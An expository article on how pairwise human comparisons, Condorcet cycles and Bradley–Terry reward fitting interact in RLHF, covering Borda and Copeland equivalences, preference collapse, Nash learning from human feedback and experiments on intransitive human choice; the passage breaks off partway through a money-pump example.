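# Pairwise preferences, cycles and game-theoretic alignment: why a single score may not represent what people prefer

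## Comparisons, majorities and cycles: the basic ideas

Developers train language models partly on human opinion. People usually compare two of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The standard training method converts the comparisons into a single score for each answer, which ranks the answers from worst to best. But a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern, because A would need a higher score than itself.

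Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Its scholars have argued about such cycles since the eighteenth century, and AI researchers have recently borrowed their tools. One result is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a family of methods that drops the scores, treats comparison as a game between two players, and trains the model toward the game's equilibrium.

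### Collecting comparisons and training on them

A comparison starts with a prompt, the text a user sends to the model. The model produces two responses and a judge picks the better one. Some developers ask judges to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the format is attractive because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it.

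*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists numerical ratings, corrections, advice and free-form comments as alternatives to comparisons. It traces the modern method to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Comparisons are simple and cheap to collect, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may hide the intensity of a preference. A judge who finds one response slightly better gives the same answer as a judge who finds it vastly better.

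The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and collected their rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 training prompts. They acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

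The training changes the model's policy, written π, which assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. The model answers a prompt by drawing a response at random according to these probabilities. One policy might produce a certain response every time, while another might produce it 70% of the time and a rival response the other 30%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two main components, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls reward modelling and fine-tuning. Developers usually begin with a model already trained on example answers, and its policy serves as the reference policy, μ. They then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response one number, so that responses which won their comparisons tend to get higher numbers. The usual fitting assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability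 of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores. Developers then train the policy, π, to maximise the average reward minus τ · KL(π‖μ), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has moved from μ and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. They include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained too hard to maximise its scores ends up exploiting its errors.

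In practice, developers repeat the cycle with new comparisons, and RLHF is now only one part of the work that follows a model's initial training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, preference training mainly shapes style and subtler preferences that nobody has managed to quantify. People can reasonably disagree about these.

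### Writing preferences as a matrix

For two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, the pairwise preference probability, P(y ≻ y′), is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y′. If 70% of judges prefer y and the rest prefer y′, P(y ≻ y′) = 0.7. The majority margin, M(y, y′), is the share who prefer y minus the share who prefer y′, which here is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When every judge must choose, M = 2P − 1, so the margin runs from −1 (everyone prefers y′) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone prefers y). To compare whole models, one can average the margin over many prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of their largest model to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, a margin of about 0.7.

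With more than two responses, the probabilities form a matrix with one row and one column per response. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has 21 voters and four candidates, which can be treated as judges and responses. Three judges rank the responses A-B-C-D from best to worst, five rank them A-C-B-D, seven rank them B-D-C-A, and six rank them C-B-D-A. Each entry below is the share of judges who prefer the row response to the column response.

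| | A | B | C | D | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.62 | – | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.33 | – | 0.32 |

Half of the matrix is redundant, since P(y′ ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ y′). A matrix of margins has the same redundancy, since M(y′, y) = −M(y, y′), and its diagonal entries are zero.

A preference is transitive if preferring X to Y and Y to Z implies preferring X to Z; otherwise it is intransitive. The majority preference in the table is transitive. The order is C, B, D, A, and a majority prefers each response to all those after it.

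Response C is therefore the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option in a head-to-head comparison. It beats B by only 11 judges to 10. The last column gives each option's Borda score, its average probability of winning against a randomly drawn comparison option, which here is the average of its row. B has the highest Borda score, at 0.70 to C's 0.60. Its lead over C comes from the comparison with D, which every judge ranks below B.

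So the Borda score of a response depends on which other responses are in the pool. Removing D and recomputing the averages puts C ahead of B, 0.57 to 0.55, even though no judge's preferences have changed.

The two ideas are named after two Frenchmen who disagreed about this kind of case. Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) defended scoring, while the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794) advocated majority votes between pairs. Both had predecessors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits the medieval writer Ramon Llull with pairwise majority voting and Nicolas Cusanus, in the fifteenth century, with a variant of Borda's count.

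Condorcet and Borda both looked at one-on-one contests, but Condorcet counted only how many a candidate won, while Borda also counted the margins. In 1785 Condorcet published an example with 81 voters in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, yet B gets the higher Borda score. He pointed out that no change to the points would make A win unless second place earned more than first, which would be absurd. A defender of Borda can reply that a one-vote lead is weak evidence of what a group wants. The dispute remains open, and it matters for RLHF because the fitted scores are closely related to Borda's.

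### The Condorcet paradox

Both of those examples have a Condorcet winner, but Condorcet discovered that there may not be one. Suppose a model has written three responses to a request for advice: A is brief, B goes through the matter step by step, and C is full of warnings. The judges fall into three equal groups, which rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The table shows how each group votes on each pair of responses.

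| Contest | A-B-C group | B-C-A group | C-A-B group | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A, with 2/3 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B, with 2/3 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C, with 2/3 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, a circle of options in which a majority prefers each option to the next. Nobody has made a mistake. Every judge has a transitive ranking and would give the same answers if asked again. The cycle appears only in the combined votes, because a different pair of groups forms the majority in each contest.

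The groups don't have to be equal in size either. These three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group contains fewer than half of the judges. Only the A-B-C group prefers A to C, so A loses to C if the other two groups together outnumber it, and the same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, in the order of the table, A beats B with 70%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%.

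Whichever response the developers choose, a majority prefers a particular other one. A knockout tournament does not solve this, because the winner depends on the order of the matches. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. If the groups are equal in size, Borda scores do not help either, since each response wins one contest with 2/3 of the vote and loses the other with 1/3, so all three score 1/2.

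Majority preferences can still rule out some responses. If we add a response D that every judge ranks last, there is still no Condorcet winner, but A, B and C each beat D. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty set of options whose members each beat every option outside it by majority. Here it contains A, B and C. No smaller set qualifies, because any one or two of the three would leave out a response that beats one of them. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option, so in the earlier example with 21 judges it contains only C. Requiring a rule to pick from the Smith set would exclude D here, but it wouldn't determine which of the other three to choose.

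### Games with no best move

The rules of rock-paper-scissors form a cycle in which paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Suppose the winner of a round gains one point, the loser loses one, and a draw scores nothing. This is a two-player zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses. The matrix gives the points for the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
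|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Any move loses to an opponent who predicts it, so a player needs to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities with which a player picks among the moves. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 wins, draws and loses equally often against an opponent who always plays rock, for an average score of zero. The average is also zero against an opponent who always plays paper or always plays scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three. Any other mixed strategy can be exploited. For example, a player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 1/4 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

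When both players use the equal mixture, neither can gain by switching strategies while the other doesn't. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy also secures the best average result that the player can be sure of, whatever the opponent does. This is a cautious way to play, since the equal mixture only breaks even on average against any opponent, even a very weak one.

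The three probabilities are equal only because the payoffs are symmetric. If rock's win over scissors counts for two points and the other payoffs stay the same, each player in equilibrium picks paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The bigger prize for rock leads to more paper because it makes rock more tempting, and paper beats rock.

### Describing people and deciding for them

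People discussing RLHF often conflate two questions. The first is whether one score per response can describe the comparisons that people make. This is a question of fit, and data can settle it. The second is what a system should do when people disagree. Even a perfect description of everyone's preferences would not answer that, because it is a question about fairness and purpose.

Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual approach treats judges as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If that is correct, developers only need to estimate the scores. If the judges really do want different things, the same calculation also determines whose preferences prevail, though it looks like ordinary statistics. Comparison data alone may not be enough to tell which case holds. For example, P(y ≻ y′) = 0.6 could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer y and 40% firmly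 prefer y′, or that everyone finds the choice close and leans slightly toward y.

Either problem can occur without the other. If 60% of people consistently prefer one of two responses and 40% prefer the other, a pair of scores reproduces the data exactly, but a policy that always gives the higher-scoring response never gives the 40% the one they prefer. No scores fit the choices of a single judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though there is no disagreement between people. Both problems occur with the three groups in Condorcet's paradox. A developer could replace the reward model with a function that compares two responses and correctly returns 2/3 for each step of the cycle. This function would describe the pairwise preferences exactly, but the developer would still have to choose between A, B, C and some mixture of them.

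## What fitting one score per response does to the comparisons

Fitting a reward model estimates scores, and when judges disagree it also acts as a voting rule. If the model can give each response any score, that rule is the Borda count. It can therefore rank a response first even when a majority prefers another, and the winner can change when developers change the pool of responses people compare.

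### The formula and the loss

Write r(y) for the score of response y. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NLHF, compares these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players.

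The formula requires the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time, but real judges' preferences may differ.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss. A comparison in which the judge preferred y⁺ to y⁻ adds

log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

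to the total. This equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 3.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points lower. Confident mistakes are expensive, so the fit will accept errors elsewhere to avoid them.

### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

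Actual reward models are neural networks trained on a small sample of comparisons. To isolate the voting rule, Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from a pool, in which y has share D(y). The average loss is then

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

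The derivative of L with respect to one score, r(y), is

D(y) · Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

Each bracket contains the predicted probability that y beats z, minus the true one. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, if we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that Borda score. So the fitted model can be wrong about every pair, but its errors for each response must average to zero.

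Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)), the predicted win rate of a response with score t. The function f is the same for all responses and always increases with t. Since f(r(y)) equals the Borda score of y, ranking responses by r gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

People have found this result several times. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957. These early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, which makes the result less surprising. Anderson and colleagues stated it in nearly its modern form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014. They studied hidden context, meaning anything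 that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting combines these contexts by Borda count.

### An example with five judges

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five people choose a favourite colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five prefer it to both red and green.

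Red wins two individual comparisons against blue and five against green, for a total of 7. Blue wins three against each rival, for a total of 6, and green wins only 2, both against blue. Red has the highest total, or Borda score, so the fit must rank it first.

If judges compare every pair equally often, minimising the loss gives r(red) − r(blue) ≈ 0.31 and r(blue) − r(green) ≈ 1.24. The table compares the resulting predictions with the judges' actual preferences.

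| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points. The model overestimates red against blue and underestimates red against green by the same amount, so red's average is correct. More data would not reduce these errors, because the figures are already based on perfect knowledge of the five judges' preferences.

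The misfit comes from pooling judges with different rankings. The Bradley–Terry formula can fit each group's ranking as closely as one likes if the score gaps are large enough, but the pooled preferences break the formula's multiplication rule for odds. Judges prefer blue to red by three to two and red to green unanimously, so the formula requires nearly all of them to prefer blue to green. Only three of the five do, because the two who like red best like blue least.

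### Cycles, which no scores can order

In the colour example, giving blue 3 points, red 2 and green 1 would match every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't produce such scores. When the majorities form a cycle, no set of scores can match them all.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. The size of the gap need not mean anything. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

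One direction is immediate, since a cycle of any length would require a response to score higher than itself.

For the other direction, Liu and colleagues arrange the responses in a chain in which each beats the next. A shorter argument is to let each response's score be the number of other responses it beats. Suppose there is no cycle and y beats y′. Then y also beats everything that y′ beats, because otherwise some z would lose to y′ and beat y, and the three would form a cycle. Since y also beats y′ itself, its score is higher.

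Anyone looking for cycles in a dataset only needs to check triples of responses. Take a cycle of four in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Liu and colleagues use the same argument to reduce a cycle of any length to a cycle of three responses.

When preferences form a cycle, the fitting procedure still returns scores, with no visible sign of failure. In the earlier example of three equal groups with rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each response has a Borda score of 1/2. The fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, although two-thirds of judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would make the same predictions if every judge found the three responses equally good, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't distinguish a population split into three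 camps from one with no preference.

### Reward models that cannot give every score

So far each response had its own score, which the fit could set freely. Real reward models calculate the scores of all responses from the same parameters, and this can cause errors even if the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right.

As a deliberately crude example, suppose a reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant. Three answers of 100, 200 and 500 words have true scores of 1, 2 and −2, and judges choose between them according to the formula. If judges compare each pair equally often, the best constant is about −0.66 per hundred words, which is negative because the long answer loses by so much. The model then scores the 100-word answer above the 200-word answer, although 73% of judges prefer the 200-word one.

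In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved a more general result about rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, as when a language model's internal representation of the text is kept and only a final layer is trained on top. For a wide class of loss functions, including the logistic one, the fitted reward can rank one response below another even when every judge prefers it. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit can't reverse a unanimous preference if the judges' rankings are transitive. If everyone prefers y to y′, then y does at least as well as y′ against every other response, and its Borda score is higher.

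All the comparisons are fitted with the same parameters, so some can override others. Halpern and colleagues explain that directions with many comparisons or large feature differences dominate the loss, and the fitted score can contradict a unanimous preference along a minor direction. Ge and colleagues replaced individual votes in the loss with majority preferences. The ranking then agreed with the majorities whenever a linear reward could do so, but it could still contradict unanimous preferences. They proved that any linear rule that uses only majority preferences has this failure.

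These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often trained reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Most developers train the representation as well as the final layer. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result beyond linear rewards to richer classes.

### The choice of responses to compare

Because Borda scores depend on which other options are in the pool, the fitted reward does too. Without green, the colour example has only one comparison, which blue wins by three to two, and the fit puts blue 0.41 above red. When green is included, the fit puts red 0.31 above blue, though no judge has changed their mind about red and blue.

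Making green rare enough has the same effect as removing it. Suppose developers draw red and blue equally often and green with probability g. Red's Borda score minus blue's is then 0.5g − 0.1, so red leads only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Sampling more weak responses may therefore change which of two strong responses gets the higher reward.

Munos and colleagues proved that this sensitivity is general. If no Bradley–Terry scores fit the preferences exactly, sampling the same responses in different proportions can change the score gaps. If some scores do fit exactly, the proportions don't matter, as long as every response still appears. Developers usually get the responses from a language model, so the scores depend partly on how often that model produces each response. Munos and colleagues count this as an argument for preference models, which take both responses as input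 and so don't need an average opponent.

Near-duplicates are an especially awkward case because language models produce so many of them. A model may phrase one answer in a dozen ways and another in only one. Suppose we replace the single blue response in the pool of red, blue and green with several versions that judges find equally good, and still draw every response equally often. With three versions of blue, red and blue tie. With four, blue wins. Adding versions of red also helps blue, because blue beats each of them by three to two. In both cases the extra versions reduce green's share of the comparisons, and red's advantage came from its comparisons with green.

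Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this problem into a formal requirement. When developers add a response that is almost identical to an existing one, the two should get almost the same reward, and the rewards of the other responses should barely change. They proved that the standard fit, even with a penalty on large scores, does not meet this requirement.

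They then proposed a weighted loss that does, as long as judges treat similar responses similarly. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Four versions of blue would then split roughly the weight that one version had before. But somebody has to choose how to measure closeness, and two answers that differ by a single "not" may be close under one measure and far apart under another. The result then depends on a deliberate choice of measure rather than on accidents of sampling. That seems like progress, though the guarantee depends on how good the measure is.

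### Majority-voted labels

Some developers collect several judgements for each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and treat the minority votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this common step changes the voting rule. A 51% majority and a 99% majority both count as 100%, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of its pairwise contests in which most judges preferred it. Copeland's rule ranks options by the number of these contests they win.

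In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the fit puts blue first. Copeland's rule ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. A response that never loses has an infinite best-fitting score, but a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite and preserves the order if all pairs are equally common. In the three-way cycle, each response wins one contest and loses one, so the scores are again equal.

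This may explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities and Condorcet winners, provided that a single judge labels each comparison. With one vote per pair, every label is unanimous, and the fit follows Copeland's rule on those labels. But the labels may not match the wider population. A randomly chosen judge has a 40% chance of preferring red to blue, and that one vote would then count as the majority. The guarantee therefore covers only the labels that developers collected, not the people whose preferences they wanted to learn.

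### From a small gap to a near-certain choice

Mistakes in the scores would matter less if the policy followed the scores loosely. The policy that best trades off the average reward against the KL penalty is

π(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio between two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(gap/τ), so dividing by a small τ magnifies every gap. The table applies this formula to the fitted colour scores, for a reference policy that picks each colour a third of the time.

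| τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 26% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

At τ = 0.05 the policy practically always picks red, which is the favourite of two people out of five.

A policy can overproduce the highest-scoring response even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to y′, the scores reproduce the 60% exactly, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The scores then differ by 0.41, and the policy picks y 60% of the time at τ = 1 but 98% of the time at τ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with the name "preference collapse" for this tendency. They describe τ as typically small in practice, and as it approaches zero the policy collapses to one response whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

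A cycle also makes the outcome arbitrary. If the three responses have exactly equal scores, the formula gives π = μ, so training doesn't change how often the model gives each one. But small differences can break this tie. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three nearly equal types whose combined preferences form a cycle. Maximising the reward then means always choosing the same response, and which response that is depends on whether one of the types is slightly rarer or slightly more common than the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that random variation in training could break the tie in the same way.

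How sudden this switch is depends on τ. In the cycle, suppose 34% of judges rank the responses A-B-C, 33% rank them B-C-A and 33% rank them C-A-B. The fit then scores A only about 0.013 above B. At τ = 0.1, that gap makes A about 14% more likely than B if the two started out equally likely. A near-tie therefore leads to a collapse only when the penalty is extremely weak or absent. In the colour example, however, the gap is large enough for a collapse at ordinary-looking values such as τ = 0.1.

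Maximising an average score can also favour a different policy from maximising the chance of winning a comparison. Munos and colleagues give three responses whose preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, with scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy has to produce the first response twice as often as the second, as a strong KL penalty might roughly require, mixing the two gives an average score of 0.73. That beats the 0.69 from always producing the third, yet judges would prefer the third response to a random draw from the mixture 50 times out of 99. The margin is tiny, but the two objectives favour different policies even though the scores fit the preferences perfectly. With no restriction on the policy, both objectives favour always producing the second response.

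### What scores are good for

Developers have good reasons to keep using scores. A hundred responses to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, but a hundred scores are enough to predict the preference in every pair. Developers can score a new response without comparing it to anything, and they can find the best of a hundred responses with a hundred evaluations. They also never have more than a small fraction of the possible comparisons. As Halpern and colleagues emphasise, a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. The shared parameters that can override a unanimous preference also make this generalisation possible.

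When the Bradley–Terry formula holds, scores don't distort the choice of winner. Liu and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring response is the Condorcet winner in this case, and that RLHF and NLHF lead to the same policy without a KL penalty. How much to worry about using scores therefore depends on how far real preferences depart from the formula.

One argument for choosing red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people out of five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable compromises over responses with narrower majority support, which is arguably sensible for a system that serves millions of people. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that it can underweight intense majority preferences in favour of everybody's second choice.

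The argument from sparse data is stronger, but it relies on an assumption that a cycle violates. Suppose judges in the symmetric cycle compare A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A beats B by two to one, and B beats C by the same margin. The fitted model multiplies these odds and predicts that 80% of judges prefer A to C. Only a third actually do, and the collected comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

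## Cycles within a single judge, human or machine

Condorcet's paradox requires several judges who disagree, but a single judge can also choose in a cycle. Psychologists have produced such choices in experiments since the 1950s, but they still disagree about whether the participants had cyclic preferences or changed their minds between questions. The same doubt applies to language models that judge other models' answers.

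### How one person's choices can form a cycle

Most options differ in several ways, and people may not weigh every difference in every comparison. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap is more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the one with more experience. Suppose there are three applicants.

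| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y on experience, because an IQ gap of 3 points is too small to count. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because their IQs differ by 6 points. The rule seems sensible for any one pair, but it produces a cycle because the small gaps the employer ignores add up to one the employer acts on. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

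A person can also produce a cycle without ignoring anything, by choosing whichever option is better in more respects. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example with three answers to an open-ended question. Answer A ranks first for rigour, second for vividness and third for richness of content. B ranks first for richness, second for rigour and third for vividness. C ranks first for vividness, second for richness and third for rigour. A therefore beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on richness and rigour, and C beats A on vividness and richness. This is Condorcet's paradox with three criteria in place of three groups of voters.

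### Marriage partners and gambles

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this idea by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, presented in pairs. The first partner was very intelligent, plain-looking and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beat one rival on two of the three attributes and lost to the other on two. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. None produced the opposite cycle. May argued that utility theory, which gives each option a number, could not even approximately describe people's preferences in many economic situations.

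Each student compared each pair only once, so a single careless answer could have created a cycle. The lack of opposite cycles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an opposite cycle would have required a student to prefer the third partner to the second, and 57 of the 62 students preferred the second.

Tversky therefore asked the same people the same questions many times. Each gamble offered a chance to win a prize and otherwise paid nothing. Gamble A paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability of winning by 1/24, up to gamble E, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The average payout rose from $1.46 for A to $1.83 for E. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to pick the larger prize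 when two gambles were neighbours, and the better odds when they were far apart.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They attended five weekly sessions and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all. Other gambles were mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. The table shows how often the first participant chose the row gamble over the column gamble.

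| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| B | – | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| C | – | – | 80% | 60% |
| D | – | – | – | 85% |

This participant usually preferred A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but chose E over A 85% of the time.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky needed a definition of transitivity that allows for variation. Let P(x ≻ y) be the probability that a given person chooses x over y. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x ≻ z) is at least 1/2. Six of the eight participants violated this condition, five of them by a statistically significant amount. One participant described choosing by prize when the gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart, but didn't think this would lead to a cycle. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants,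 they were almost certain their choices had satisfied it.

These results don't show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected the participants and designed the gambles to produce cycles. He wrote that he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and he noted that earlier preference experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Fewer people met his screening criterion when he changed the gambles. Of 36 other undergraduates, 13 met it with the original gambles, six when he widened the gaps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the gaps in prizes.

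### A cycle or a change of mind

The main objection to Tversky's conclusion is that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity while having a transitive preference at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a professor who lets a student choose two possible meeting places and then picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and each day she has a single ranking by distance. Her three rankings are those of the three groups in Condorcet's paradox. Over many meetings, her preferences seem cyclic because she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

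Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test. Suppose a person has some transitive ranking whenever they answer, but the ranking can change from one question to the next. Then, for any three options,

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ x) ≤ 2.

The reason is that no ranking can put x above y, y above z, and z above x. Each ranking agrees with at most two of these three statements, so the average number of agreements across rankings can't exceed 2. This condition is a version of the triangle inequality. The professor's choices add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy it.

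Some choices pass Tversky's test but fail this one. Another professor in the same example picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The three majority choices fit a single ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. But the professor picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre the other 30% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 is 2.1, above the maximum of 2 for any mixture of rankings.

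Tversky's first participant shows how hard it is to fail the test convincingly. For gambles A, C and E, the three shares are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85. Their total of 2.15 is above the limit of 2, but with 20 choices per pair its standard error is about 0.17. In May's study, the shares of students who agreed with each step of the cycle were 39/62, 57/62 and 33/62, which add up to 2.08, and the excess is again smaller than its standard error. Both results are therefore compatible with people who always had a ranking, though May's students would have had to change their rankings a great deal between questions to produce 17 cycles.

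Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. They concluded that violations of the triangle inequality occurred no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance. They also criticised the common practice of counting cycles. If someone's choices match a ranking of 102 items except for one reversed pair, that reversal can create one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two items are.

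Passing the test doesn't prove that a person is transitive. If someone has a real cycle but often answers carelessly, the three shares may add up to less than 2. The test assumes nothing about how often people switch between rankings, so almost any weak cycle can be explained as a change of mind, and only a strong cycle can rule out transitivity.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, retested Tversky's prediction because his statistical analysis had not allowed each participant to have a different true ranking. Birnbaum (2010) ran three tests of the idea that people ignore small differences on one attribute and move on to the next. Few people's choices fitted any version of this idea.

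Other evidence suggests that some cycles are real. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) for cycles in human preference data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recorded both people's choices and their response times. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times can help to separate real preferences from noise. They concluded that noise alone could not explain all of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity. On balance, some people probably do have cyclic preferences about some carefully constructed options, but the experiments don't suggest that cycles are common in ordinary choices.

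### The money pump

Many philosophers and economists think that cyclic preferences are irrational. Their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose Ann prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and owns C.

1. A trader offers her B in exchange for C and one cent. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.
2. The trader offers her A in exchange for B and one cent. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.
3. The trader offers her C in exchange for A and one cent. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

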